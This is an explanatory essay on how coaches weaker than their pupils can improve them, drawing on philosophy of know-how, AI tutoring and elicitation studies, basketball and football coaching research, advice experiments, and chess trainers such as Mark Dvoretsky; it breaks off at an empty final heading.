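# How weaker coaches improve stronger performers, and what transfers to AI

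## What it means to coach someone better than you

Mark Dvoretsky, a Moscow chess trainer whose playing strength peaked at an Elo rating of 2540, coached Artur Yusupov, who reached 2680 and at one point ranked third in the world. Yusupov attributes much of his success to Dvoretsky's training methods.

A weaker coach is one who does the task worse than the performer at the time of the coaching. Such coaches are common in sport, music and the professions. Any improvement they bring about must come at least partly from something other than passing on their own ability. The same puzzle now comes up in artificial intelligence, where the performer is a computer program and the coach is a person or a less able program.

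### Doing, judging, explaining, arranging practice

"Knowing skiing" can mean at least four things: being able to ski, to judge a run, to explain what to change, or to arrange practice so that the change sticks. Philosophers distinguish these with a standard example, which Barker (2024) examines at length in *Knowing How and Being Able*. Pat has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years and has never been able to do them, yet some of his students have won international medals. When three philosophers presented the example to 190 people, 81% judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them. Because Pat is fictional, this result is evidence about how people use the words "know how", not about ski instruction.

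Barker thinks the 81% are using the words "know how" loosely. In his view, Pat knows how one does the stunts, much as a customer who has watched a barista knows how one pulls an espresso, but he knows no way to do them himself. Barker compares him with Albert, an unathletic scientist who has studied which muscles a skier contracts and when, and concludes that Pat knows how to do the stunts no more than Albert does. Pat may simply be the better teacher. Whoever is right about "know how", teaching takes extra techniques, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whom Barker cites, listed as "ability to abstract, ability to express and ability to impress".

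Ryle also saw a limit to explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Knowledge How* gives the example of a learner who watches a swimmer, hears from an instructor that this is a way the learner could swim too, and believes it. The belief is true, but the learner still lacks the skill and would drown. "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated," Ryle wrote, and inculcating is gradual. So a coach who explains perfectly may still need to know what the pupil should practice from day to day.

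The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that someone who has never practised in a field can have technical judgement as good as a practitioner's. Such a person needs what they call interactional expertise, which is fluency in the talk of a field, acquired by long immersion among its practitioners. They name sports coaches who never played as one example. Collins spent nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists and then passed as one in a test where judges tried to tell the impostor from the real physicist by their answers. The rules banned mathematical questions, and editors removed obvious marks of style. Collins and Evans call the strongest form of their claim a bold conjecture, which seems right. Their test also measured only how well Collins could talk about physics, so it doesn't show whether his advice could improve a physicist's work.

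Researchers can score an AI tutor's problem-solving and teaching separately. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) tested a range of language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots) and found that skill at solving mathematics problems "does not immediately translate to good teaching". *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) similarly reports that models proficient at solving school mathematics problems are much weaker at applying teaching principles and writing valid practice problems. In *Sherpa* (2026), training a model specifically to teach raised its average score on the teaching part of MathTutorBench from 52.5% to 79.2%. Those scores rate the tutor's replies, though, and a highly rated reply may not help a pupil.

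### Weaker in which sense

Some coaches, such as retired champions, are worse than their pupils now but were once as good. Philosophers give the example of a master pianist who loses both arms in an accident but, most of us would say, still knows how to play. If such a coach's pupils improve, the coach may simply be passing on his or her own skill.

Dvoretsky's rating never reached Yusupov's best, and Pat never landed the stunts. Such coaches are more interesting evidence than coaches who were once as good as their students, because they can't be passing on a level of skill they once had.

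Some coaches are worse than the performer at the task overall but better at one part of it. A trainer who would lose a match to the pupil may still play certain endgames better, and Albert presumably knows more about muscle timing than most skiers do. It isn't puzzling that such a coach can help with that part. Experiments with AI usually report a capability gap, the difference in accuracy between performer and coach when each works alone. A single number can easily hide a part of the task at which the coach is better.

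### What the coach might be supplying

There are several candidates, and they ask very different things of the coach:

- Information the performer lacks, such as a fact about the task or a view of the performance from outside.
- A second look. The coach asks the performer to check, and the performer finds the mistake unaided.
- A choice among options. The performer produces several attempts and the coach picks one, which takes judgement but no ability to produce any of them.
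- A practice plan: what to work on, in what order and for how long. Deliberate practice, meaning practice built around specific weaknesses with feedback and repetition, is the best-known kind.
- Motivation, or hours of work that the performer would not otherwise have put in.

A grateful pupil's word is weak evidence of what a coach contributed, because almost anybody could supply a second look or some encouragement. The coach's contribution should be measured against what the performer would have achieved in the same time with no coach, or with a content-free prompt, which is a request to look again without identifying what is wrong. If "check that once more" works as well as the coach's detailed comments, the comments added nothing. No one can rerun Yusupov's career without Dvoretsky, and a gifted junior who studies for thousands of hours will improve under many kinds of training. Gifted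 juniors also seek out famous trainers.

An AI performer is easy to rerun with a different coach. *TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used one small language model as the student and a series of models as the teacher. The questions came from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination. The teacher saw the syllabus topics behind each question, but not the question itself, and taught them in a dialogue of up to 30 turns. The student could then refer to the whole lesson when it answered. On 166 mathematics questions, the student alone got 60.5% right. Giving it the list of topics without a teacher raised its score by 4.4 points. The total gain was 6.0 points with a copy of itself as teacher, 7.1 with the much larger GPT-5, and 7.6 with the best teacher.

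Li and colleagues call the effect of the bare list modest and stress what the teaching added, but their results can also be read less favorably. A list of topics alone produced more than half of the best teacher's gain, and a teacher exactly as able as the student produced nearly four fifths of it. GPT-5 trailed the winner by half a point, which is less than one question. The experiment doesn't test weaker coaches, since none of the teachers was meant to be weaker than the student, but it shows how much of a coach's apparent effect a simple comparison condition can reproduce.

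Other subjects make the choice of comparison look more important still.

| Subject | Student alone | Topic list, no teacher | Taught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| History | 77.4% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Physics | 71.9% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| Chemistry | 72.2% | 67.0% | 66.5% |

In physics, teaching by GPT-5 leads to scores about two points higher than the topic list does, but three points lower than no help at all. Anyone who compared it only with the list would have reported that GPT-5 was a successful teacher.

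Li and colleagues also gave some of the teachers example problems to use in the mathematics lessons. GPT-5's gain fell from 7.1 points to 4.1, slightly less than the topic list achieves by itself, and the gains of two other strong models fell further. In the transcripts, the teachers had drifted away from the underlying ideas and into correcting the student's mistakes on particular examples.

### When the performer is a language model

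A language model takes in text and continues it, a small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by running it on examples, measuring how badly it predicts them, and adjusting the parameters so that it predicts better. Most training is pretraining, on a huge body of general text. Shorter rounds of post-training, or fine-tuning, then adapt the model to follow instructions or do a particular job.

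A prompt, by contrast, is just the text that the user enters, and it doesn't change any of the model's parameters. A frozen model is one whose parameters stay fixed throughout, so a coach can influence it only through text. The student in the Gaokao experiment was frozen. Without the lesson, its score would return to 60.5%, whereas a human pupil keeps whatever they have learned.

A model's ordinary answers can fall well short of its ability. One reason is that prompts often leave the kind of answer wanted unclear. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which might lead to "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A better prompt, or an example or two, makes the intended kind of answer clear. Another reason is chance, since the same model may answer the same question differently on each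 try. The Gaokao student was right on 60.5% of single attempts in mathematics, but given 64 attempts it answered 97.6% of the questions correctly at least once. Li and colleagues treat that gap as an estimate of latent ability. It is a poor estimate here because the questions are multiple choice, and 64 blind guesses among four options would almost always include the right answer.

Better evidence comes from how little it takes to bring an ability out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the difference between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few parameters seem too few to hold a new skill. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that some techniques applied after training improve a model as much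 as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for under 1% of the cost. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have drawn latent abilities out of models long after release, so developers do not always find them early.

Elicitation gets a system to show an ability it already has, while teaching gives it a new one. The line between them is not always clear. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts an ability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Donoway and colleagues allow that training may also only elicit an ability, which seems the better view given what training a hundred parameters can do. They also point out that behaviour alone may not distinguish the two cases. Two models can both fail a test completely, one because it lacks the ability and the other because the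 test didn't elicit it.

Their proposal is to measure how much a model has to absorb before it succeeds. Each training example has a cost, the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's own predictions: one bit if the model gave that answer a probability of one half, three bits if it gave one eighth. The measure, excess description length (EDL), adds up how far the model's cost on each example, just before training on it, exceeds the finished model's average cost on new examples:

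EDL = sum over all examples of (cost just before training on the example − finished model's average cost on new examples)

Random labels give an EDL of about zero because nothing in them carries over to new cases. When the learner already has the ability, a tiny amount of information may be enough to bring it out. In a toy model, a learner is choosing among 1,024 possible rules and sees one example that fits only one of them. That example removes ten bits of uncertainty, even if its label is just yes or no. *Bits That Count* applies EDL to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to comparable performance, and in many cases one training example brought out a large share of what the model could do.

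This matters for weaker coaches because they cannot supply a large body of knowledge they do not have, but they might well supply the small amount of information needed to pick out something the performer can already do. It is still unclear whether a coach's remark works the way one well-chosen training example does, since the examples in these experiments came with correct answers and a weaker coach's remarks often will not.

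People increasingly have to guide AI systems that outperform them, but the usual way of training a model depends on labelers who are more capable than the model. Ansh, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, describes two responses. One is to strengthen the overseer, often with help from the AI system itself. The other is weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's imperfect labels and, ideally, performs better than those labels. Ansh also divides tasks into those people can do, those they can only evaluate, and those they can neither do nor evaluate, and argues that these categories don't rank tasks by difficulty. Designing secure cryptography may be just as hard as research on making advanced AI safe, and people may be better at evaluating the cryptography only because they have put more work into it.

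## Do better players give better coaching? Basketball records and advice experiments

If coaches helped mainly by passing on their own skill, the best players should become the best coaches. Professional basketball is a good place to test this because the results are public and the head coaches had very different playing careers. Nearly all of them are weaker than the players they coach, since a man of fifty can't do what his players do, but only the former stars among them ever could.

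### Former stars as head coaches

In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) collected the records of 68 head coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the top American league, from the 1996–97 season to 2002–03. The records cover 219 coach-seasons, each of which is one coach's results with one team in all or part of a season. They sorted the coaches into those who never played in the NBA, those who played but were never all-stars (players chosen as among the season's best), and former all-stars.

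| | Never played in the NBA | Played, never an all-star | Former all-star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches | 26 | 26 | 16 |
| Coach-seasons | 75 | 78 | 66 |
| Games won | 44.5% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| Average playoff score | 0.71 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| New coaches: games the team won the season before | 40.4% | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| New coaches: games won in the first season | 35.4% | 39.1% | 49.5% |

The playoff score runs from 0 for a team that missed the playoffs to 5 for the champion. The last two rows cover only 56 coaches in their first season with a team.

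The gap of nearly nine points between all-stars and coaches who never played in the league is about half a standard deviation. That is noticeable, but a team's results also depend on much else. Coaches without an NBA career may still have been good players, in college or abroad. At least one of them won 74.4% of his games in one season.

Former stars might simply get better teams to coach. To allow for that, Goodall and colleagues fitted an equation of roughly this form:

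winning percentage = a × coach's playing record + b × player payroll + team effect + chance

Payroll is a proxy for the players' talent. Both payroll and the coach's record are measured relative to the league average for that season. The team effect, or fixed effect, is a separate constant for each team that accounts for whatever stays the same about the team over the seven seasons, such as its arena or city. The comparison is therefore mostly between seasons when the same team had different kinds of coach.

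With controls for payroll and team effects, teams won 5.9 percentage points more of their games under a coach who was a former all-star (standard error 2.8). The difference rose to 11.4 points (standard error 4.7) with further controls for the coach's age, race and coaching experience. Over an 82-game season, that is about five to nine extra wins. The length of a coach's playing career seems to matter less than whether he was an all-star. Each year of playing in the NBA was associated with an increase of 0.3 to 0.9 points, and some of those estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

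Goodall and colleagues translate their result into a gap of about six places in the 29-team ranking between a typical former all-star and a coach who never played. They use the largest estimate from this equation, given by its fullest version, in which each all-star season is worth 2.3 points. A typical former all-star had five such seasons, worth 11.5 points in total, or about six places for an average team. The smallest estimate, 0.7 points per season, gives only about two places. The equation also assigns zero all-star seasons both to coaches who never played and to those who played but were never all-stars, so the six places are the gap between all-stars and all other coaches.

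If former stars coach better, teams should improve when they hire one. Teams that hired a former all-star improved slightly in his first season, while teams that hired someone who had never played in the league got worse, and none of those 17 teams reached the playoffs. Adjusting for the previous season's record, Goodall and colleagues estimate that new all-star coaches added 9.1 points more than other new coaches (standard error 4.0).

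Bad teams tend to improve whoever coaches them. *Special ones?* (Bryson, Buraimo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of football (soccer) by Van Ours and Van Tuijl, who found that results improved after a club dismissed its coach, but improved just as much in matching cases where the club kept him. Such a recovery can't easily explain the basketball figures, because the teams that hired non-players had done worse the season before than the teams that hired all-stars, and so had more room to improve. The small number of teams is a bigger concern. The non-players' teams went from winning 35.4% of their games to winning 46.2% a year later, in some cases perhaps under yet another coach, and swings that large make a single season weak evidence.

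Teams also choose their coaches, and their choices may depend on how well they expect to do. Goodall and colleagues tried to deal with this by using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect which coach a team gets but don't otherwise affect its results. The method uses only the differences between coaches that these factors predict. Their instruments included the coach's height, whether he had played as a guard, and whether he was born or went to college in the team's state. The all-star effect was larger than before, at 22.9 points without team effects (standard error 8.1) and 17.0 points with them (standard error 9.9). When they added the coaches' years of birth as instruments too, it fell to 8.8 and 6.8 points.

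These estimates are less reassuring than they look. The researchers set height, the strongest instrument for the coach's playing record, to zero for every coach who had not played in the NBA. Since the former players were around 78 inches tall, the variable mostly indicates whether a coach had played. It is hard to see how it could remove bias that arises because teams hire players and non-players by different standards.

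Goodall and colleagues also tested whether the effect of having a former star as coach depends on how expensive a team's players are. Former stars might make more difference to expensive teams, because great players respect them, or to cheaper teams, whose players have more to learn. Across 24 versions of their equations, half of the estimates were positive, half were negative, and only one was statistically significant. So there is no sign that the best players particularly need a coach who was once as good as they are, at least within a league where every player is an expert.

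### Other leagues, other answers

College basketball partly supports the NBA result. Slonaker (2024), in *Does Possessing Elite Technical Experience Lead to Future Leadership Success?*, followed 214 head coaches in the seven highest-spending American college conferences over sixteen seasons. Coaches who had played in the NBA had more successful teams, especially if they had played there longer. One statistical rating of how well they had played predicted their teams' results, but another did not. College coaches also recruit their players, and a gifted teenager may well pick a college because a former NBA player coaches there. That would improve the team's record even if the coaching were no better.

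Other studies have found no link between playing and coaching success, or a negative one. *Professional Playing Experience Does Not Lead to Professional Coaching Success* (Schempp, McCullick and colleagues, 2010) covered 134 head coaches from three American sports, each with at least three full seasons' worth of games. The correlation between professional playing experience and winning percentage was −0.16 in baseball, −0.05 in basketball and 0.00 in American football. None differed significantly from zero.

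Their title is too strong for their data. With only 38 basketball coaches, their result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.27. In Goodall and colleagues' data, years played in the NBA explain 3.9% of the variation in winning percentage when no other variable is included, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2, within that range. So the two studies may not disagree about the NBA, although they cover somewhat different years and measure success over different periods. The three-season minimum also leaves out coaches who were fired quickly, some of whom may have been former stars hired for their fame.

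Pijanowski (2024), in *Do experts make better leaders*, made three comparisons within the NBA, and none favored expert players. Expert players were a minority among the best head coaches in the league's history. Those who became head coaches had poor records as a group. Among all the head coaches of a single season, league insiders who had not been expert players did best as a group, and former expert players did worst.

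The first of these comparisons is weak. Only 16 of the 68 coaches in the earlier study were former all-stars, so all-stars would probably be a minority among the best coaches even if they coached somewhat better than the others. The single-season comparison covers about thirty coaches, and few of them can have been stars. The poor records of the great players who went into coaching are harder to dismiss. Pijanowski suspects that stars are more likely to become head coaches without first working as assistants, and so have less training for the job.

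Football has produced the largest samples. In *The Contribution of Managers to Organizational Success*, Muehlheusser, Schneemann and colleagues (2016) analyzed 103 managers over 21 seasons of the Bundesliga, the top German league. Teams whose manager had been a professional player won 0.107 fewer points per game than other teams (standard error 0.047), or between three and four points over a 34-match season. Adjusting for team budgets hardly changed the gap. Whether the manager had played for his country made no difference.

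Only 14 of the 103 managers had not been professional players, so a few unusually good ones could produce the whole result. The standard error probably understates that risk because Muehlheusser and colleagues grouped their data by half-season. This does not allow for several seasons under one manager not being independent evidence about him. Goodall and colleagues did allow for this with their coaches.

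The disadvantage does not show up over a longer period in the same league. In *High Performers = Better Leaders?*, Schleu, Krumm and colleagues (2023) gathered data on all 407 men who were head coaches in the Bundesliga between 1963 and 2019, of whom 98 had no professional playing career. They measured the former players' ability by the number of matches played and by the average mark that journalists at the magazine *Kicker* gave them after each match. They measured coaching by points per game, the ratio of goals scored to goals conceded, and how many matches the coach lasted. In a coach's first Bundesliga season, the correlations between the playing and coaching measures averaged 0.06. After adjusting for the team's previous standing, the link between matches played and points per game was practically zero in the first, second and third seasons.

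Schleu and colleagues also compared coaches who had played professionally with those who had not. Only one of nine comparisons favored the former players. Their teams had a slightly better goal ratio in the coach's first season, but the advantage was gone by the second. According to Schleu and colleagues, most earlier research on promoting high performers to lead others has found negative, mixed or non-significant results. One exception, cited by Goodall and colleagues, is a study by Dawson and Dobson of British football in the 1990s, in which managers who had been international players did better.

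### How hiring distorts the records

A club may hire a famous former player as manager because of his name. Muehlheusser and colleagues point out that a manager without a playing career usually has to start in the lower divisions and reaches the Bundesliga only after doing well there, while former professionals often start in the top two divisions. Many sports also let former professionals take condensed courses that skip the entry-level coaching qualifications.

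Suppose, for example, that coaching skill runs from 1 to 10, and that each score is equally common among former stars and among non-players. Clubs will hire a star who scores at least 4, because his name sells tickets, but a non-player must score at least 8. The stars with jobs then average 7, and the non-players with jobs average 9. Anyone who studied only working coaches would wrongly conclude that having been a star lowers coaching skill by two points.

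The distortion can even hide a real advantage. Suppose that having been a star adds one point to a person's coaching score, so that the stars' scores run from 2 to 11. The stars whom clubs hire would then average 7.5 and the non-players would still average 9, so stars would look 1.5 points worse even though stardom helps.

So playing experience could be quite useful to a coach despite the negative result from the Bundesliga and the lack of correlations elsewhere. If NBA teams hire in the same way, the true advantage of former all-stars would be larger than Goodall and colleagues estimate. Muehlheusser and colleagues suspect that the NBA is different, because players there usually start in a lower coaching job and only the successful ones are promoted. They count 13 former NBA players among the 30 head coaches of the 2016–17 season, 11 of whom had held another coaching position first. But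 Pijanowski thinks that stars in particular tend to skip that step, and we can't tell from the count whether he is right, because it mixes stars with ordinary players. Nobody has data on the people who wanted these jobs and never got them, so the size of the distortion in any league is unknown.

The example also applies to the weaker coaches people remember. Dvoretsky never reached Yusupov's rating, but he was presumably far better at coaching than most players of his strength. The success of a few such people is weak evidence of how well a typical weaker player would coach.

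### A win record measures more than coaching

Bryson and colleagues write that a football head coach typically appoints the support staff, picks the team for each match, develops the players' skills, decides on tactics and sometimes has a say in which players the club buys. Only the work on skills resembles what a trainer does with a pupil, and a coach could win more matches by picking a better team without improving any player.

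Goodall and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. Former stars may know the game more deeply and pass that knowledge on, or they may see winning strategies that others miss. NBA players, who were earning an average of four to five million dollars a year, may take orders more readily from a former great player. Great players on other teams may also want to play for him. Of these explanations, only passing on knowledge would make an individual player better at basketball.

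Research suggests that coaches do little to improve individual players, or at least that they don't differ much in how well they do it. Bryson and colleagues cite a study of the NBA by Berri and colleagues and one of baseball by Bradbury, both of which found that coaches have little effect on individual performance on average. A few coaches could still help a great deal, even if the average effect is near zero. The studies also compare professional coaches with one another, and if they are all about equally good, switching coaches will do little even if having one is essential.

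Win records can rank coaches against each other, but they can't show what the players would have achieved with no coach. Teams in a league win half their games on average, however good the coaching is. If every NBA coach doubled the skill of his players overnight, the standings would look much the same.

Coaches do differ in ability, however. German managers often move between clubs, which let Muehlheusser and colleagues separate the manager's contribution from the club's. A team with a manager at the 80th percentile of ability won 0.30 more points per game than a team with one at the 20th, or about ten more points over a season. Estimates from earlier seasons also helped predict later ones. The managers' own playing careers are a poor guide to this ability.

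### Advice from good and bad players

Researchers can remove the hiring problem by deciding at random who advises whom. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson did this in a series of studies with 8,693 participants, published in 2022 as *Tips From the Top*.

Most of the studies used a game called Word Scramble, in which the player has 60 seconds to find as many words as possible on a four-by-four board of letters. Each word must have at least three letters and follow a path of touching squares without using any square twice, and proper nouns don't count (Young, 2022, *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*).

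In the first study, more than 1,100 people played three rounds. The researchers then told them that 100 earlier players had written advice and asked whose advice they wanted. Most chose the top performers, because they expected them to give the best advice.

The second study tested whether they were right. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice—They Just Give More*, 100 advisers played six rounds, wrote advice for future players and rated how good their own advice was. Another 2,085 people then played six rounds. Some read advice from one randomly chosen adviser after their first round, and the rest received no advice.

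The people who got advice did better after reading it, and tended to keep improving with each later round. Practice must account for some of that, since the advisers had also improved over their six rounds without help. But advice from the best performers was no more helpful, on average, than advice from the rest. The pattern was similar in a comparable study with darts.

The advisers who played best thought they had given the best advice, and the people who received it agreed. The recipients didn't know how well their adviser had played, so reputation can't have swayed them. To find out what had, the researchers asked two assistants who didn't know the hypotheses to code the advice for seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate and obvious it was, and how easy it was to act on. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful the advice seemed. Top performers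 had written more suggestions, but the number of suggestions didn't correlate with how much the advice actually helped.

In this experiment, both the givers and the receivers of advice misjudged it in the same direction, which is another reason to discount the testimony of grateful pupils and the confidence of coaches. Experiments with AI have had comparable results. GPT-5 taught the Gaokao student only slightly better than a copy of the student did, and some larger AI critics give advice no more useful than a smaller model's.

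Levari and colleagues suggest several reasons why good players' advice wasn't better. Skilled players may no longer think consciously about the basics, so a natural baseball hitter might never mention balance or grip to a beginner. They may also be poor communicators, or their long lists may have contained more good ideas than anyone could use at once. Young notes that recipients with more time might have got more out of the longer advice, though the studies did not test this. She also says the researchers distinguish advice on how to do something from advice on what to do, since a billionaire who can't teach anyone to invest may still know which shares to buy.

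Random assignment makes this much better evidence about advice than any coaching record, but it covers only a narrow kind of advice. The recipients were beginners at a game that takes a minute to play. The best advisers were the best of a hundred people who had played it six times, and the gap between them and the worst was tiny compared with that between an NBA all-star and someone who never made the league. Each adviser wrote a note without having seen the recipient play, so nobody could respond to a particular player's mistakes, which is a large part of what coaches do when they watch.

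The results also don't carry over easily from beginners to experts. A beginner at a word game can gain from almost any sensible hint, such as trying a plural "s" on the end of every noun, but a tournament player already knows to do that. Mediocre players can think of such hints as easily as good players can, so their advice may have been equally useful because the recipients still had easy things to learn. To find out whether a weak player can advise a strong one, someone would have to give the same advice to people who already outscored the advisers.

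### When experts explain too abstractly

Levari and colleagues could only suggest that skilled players have trouble putting their skill into words. In *Bothered by abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) compared the instructions that experts and beginners gave novices for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners, and fewer concrete ones. Hinds and colleagues think experts may find it hard to pass on their knowledge because of how they organize it, particularly how abstractly.

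This fits how skill usually develops. Someone who has wired hundreds of circuits sees the layout as a few familiar units and no longer has to work out where each wire goes. They are likely to describe those units when asked for instructions. A person who learned the task last week still remembers the individual wires and which ones were confusing.

The experiment compared teachers of novices, who knew less about the task than either kind of teacher, so it doesn't show that weaker coaches have a natural advantage in explaining. An expert can already do the concrete steps, often without thinking, and gains little from hearing a less skilled person spell them out. An abstract remark that baffles a novice may help an expert, but someone who has never performed at that level may find it hard to come up with one.

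## Chess trainers and their stronger pupils

Because chess players have ratings, we can measure how much weaker a trainer is than a pupil. A player's Elo rating goes up after better results than expected and down after worse ones. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, the trainer's expected score per game against the pupil is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_pupil − R_coach) / 400))

where R_pupil and R_coach are the two ratings. Players with equal ratings should average 0.5 each. Dvoretsky's peak of 2540 is 140 points below Yusupov's 2680. Dividing 140 by 400 gives 0.35, and 10^0.35 is about 2.24, so E is 1/3.24, or about 0.31. In a ten-game match, Dvoretsky would lose by about seven points to three.

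That comparison uses Dvoretsky's rating from January 1976 and Yusupov's from July 1995, and ratings from different decades are hard to compare. Dvoretsky writes in *For Friends & Colleagues* (2014) that inflation gradually devalued ratings. If he is right, a rating of 2540 indicated a stronger player in 1976 than in 1995, and the real gap was smaller than 140 points. Inflation affects world rankings less, and on those Dvoretsky peaked at 37th and Yusupov at third.

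### When the pupil became stronger

A trainer whose peak rating is lower than his pupil's may still have been the stronger player for part of their work together. Yusupov became Dvoretsky's student in autumn 1975, at age 15, when Dvoretsky was about 35th in the world. Two years later Yusupov won the World Junior Championship. In 1980 he became a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, which Dvoretsky never earned. He probably overtook his trainer around then. They worked together for decades, so Dvoretsky was the weaker player for most of their partnership, but probably not during the years when Yusupov improved fastest.

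Vladimir Grabinsky, who coaches the Ukrainian youth team, is an International Master, one rank below grandmaster, and his rating never passed 2407. Biographies credit him with twelve pupils who became grandmasters but name only eleven. At least one of those, Nataliya Buksa, holds the separate title of woman grandmaster, which has lower requirements. The grandmaster Boris Gelfand writes that Grabinsky worked with close to ten players from their early years until they reached about 2650. He must have been stronger than they were at the start, but the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500, so any who were still with him when they earned it had overtaken him.

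Alexander Shakarov earned the Soviet master title in 1975 and began coaching Garry Kasparov the next year, when Kasparov was about 13. Kasparov became a master at 15 and world champion at 22. Shakarov was one of several coaches and stayed with him until Kasparov retired in 2005. Kasparov called him one of the most dedicated workers he had ever met, and in 1984 the two published a book about a chess opening. The praise and the book suggest that Shakarov helped a good deal with research, which a weaker player can do well if he puts in the hours.

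| Coach | Coach's peak | Pupil | Pupil's rating | Coach's expected points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvoretsky | 2540 | Yusupov at his peak | 2680 | 0.31 |
| Dvoretsky | 2540 | Viswanathan Anand in 1995 | 2725 | 0.26 |
| Grabinsky | 2407 | A new grandmaster | 2500 | 0.37 |
| Grabinsky | 2407 | His best pupils, according to Gelfand | about 2650 | 0.20 |

Pupils who were stronger from the start are better evidence. Vladimir Chuchelov, a grandmaster who peaked at 2608, coached Fabiano Caruana from 2011 to 2015. Caruana had already passed that rating, and he became one of the world's top few players while they worked together. But he was only 18 when they began, so he might well have kept improving with someone else.

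Dvoretsky's work with Anand went badly. They spent six days together in 1995, shortly before Anand played Kasparov for the world championship. Anand understood most positions almost at once and moved quickly. Dvoretsky told Shah and Mokal (2016), in *Mark Dvoretsky's final interview*, that he wanted Anand to recognize the positions in which he had to stop and calculate. Anand agreed in theory, but Dvoretsky couldn't get him to think for more than a couple of minutes. In the eleventh game of the match, Anand turned down a draw and later lost after a blunder that, according to Dvoretsky, he played instantly.

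If this account is right, a weaker coach found a real weakness in one of the best players in the world within a week, but the discovery didn't help the player. Dvoretsky told the story two decades later, however, knowing how Anand had lost, and he may have remembered his diagnosis as more precise than it was. In the second part of the interview, Shah describes Dvoretsky's work with another leading grandmaster, Veselin Topalov, as highly successful.

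### Dvoretsky's methods

Dvoretsky usually began by going through the pupil's own games, looking for a recurring mistake and for clues to the pupil's personality, and based the training on what he found. In *The big Dvoretsky interview, part 3*, he similarly advises players who are stuck to analyze the reasons for their trouble first, because people differ. Alexey Dreev's weakness was the endgame, the last phase of a game, when few pieces remain. Dvoretsky says that after they worked on it, it became the strongest part of Dreev's play.

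For exercises, he kept a file of positions on index cards. He sorted them by theme, such as maneuvering, exploiting an advantage or training intuition, and wrote players' initials on each card to track who had solved it. He tried to collect original positions, since pupils could find unoriginal ones in a book at home. He thought of chess as a sport, in which players have to train skills as well as learn information. He told Shah and Mokal that many trainers treat it as a game of information and spend all their time on openings.

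Dvoretsky made his pupils work on a position before he discussed it. At a training camp in 1977, he had Yusupov and Sergey Dolmatov play out a position that he had analyzed thoroughly. Dolmatov quickly went wrong and lost. Dvoretsky sent him away to find out what he should have done, and Dolmatov returned within minutes, sure that he had the answer. Dvoretsky doubted it and suggested that he check again, because a wrong answer would mean running a lap of about 0.6 miles. Dolmatov insisted on showing his solution, which was wrong. Three minutes later he came back with another wrong solution and had to run a second lap.

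The prompt "Check it again" contains no chess advice, and it failed twice here because Dolmatov was too impatient to act on it. Dvoretsky's prepared analysis helped more. He had spent far longer on the position than Dolmatov had, so he could confidently reject wrong answers and leave Dolmatov to find the right one. This would also work with a pupil stronger than the trainer, because a trainer who has studied a position for hours can know its solution better than a grandmaster who has looked at it for ten minutes.

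### Which parts need a strong player

Dvoretsky thought his playing strength mattered most for working out why a pupil made a particular mistake. In a 1977 game that he found especially upsetting, Yusupov gave up a rook for a knight, which was tempting and playable. He then put a bishop on the square one of his knights needed, leaving the knight stuck at the edge of the board. Dvoretsky saw this as one of Yusupov's rare but serious errors of evaluation, and concluded that Yusupov was an excellent strategist with unreliable intuition. A much weaker player might have seen that the bishop move was bad, but could hardly have connected it with errors in other games. Still, Dvoretsky could take as long as he liked to analyze the mistake, while Yusupov had to choose his moves with the clock running.

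Building the file also took some chess strength, because a training position with a faulty solution does more harm than good, but it mostly took patience. Dvoretsky drew the diagrams by hand, ten to a page, and left space for two more in case any turned out to be wrong.

Much of his other work needed no chess strength at all:

- When the Soviet sports authorities wouldn't support a separate training camp for Yusupov and Dolmatov, he threatened to refuse to go to the World Junior Championship and to blame them for the likely failure. They gave in.
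- He made Dolmatov do morning exercises and keep to a daily schedule.
- He wanted Yusupov to understand a certain opening better, so he invited Alexander Kochiev, an expert on it, to explain his ideas. Yusupov used the opening to beat the eventual runner-up at the World Junior Championship.

Dvoretsky also scolded Dolmatov before the last round of a youth tournament in 1977, when Dolmatov had just lost badly and had to face Kasparov. He deliberately exaggerated his anger and threatened to have Dolmatov ruled out of the European championship if he ever skipped his exercises again. Dolmatov won, the only time he beat Kasparov in a tournament. Dvoretsky credits the threat, but his own notes on the game show that Dolmatov made a mistake on move 24 that Kasparov could have punished. One win is weak evidence that scolding works.

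A trainer may help a lot just by changing how pupils spend their time. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* studied 44,213 Chess.com players and found that they spent more than 90% of their time on games. Activities closer to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement for the time spent. The players chose their own activities, so part of this difference may be because the keenest learners did more exercises. Even if the true advantage is much smaller, a trainer who can't solve the exercises unaided could still help a pupil by replacing some games with them.

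### Coaching in players' histories

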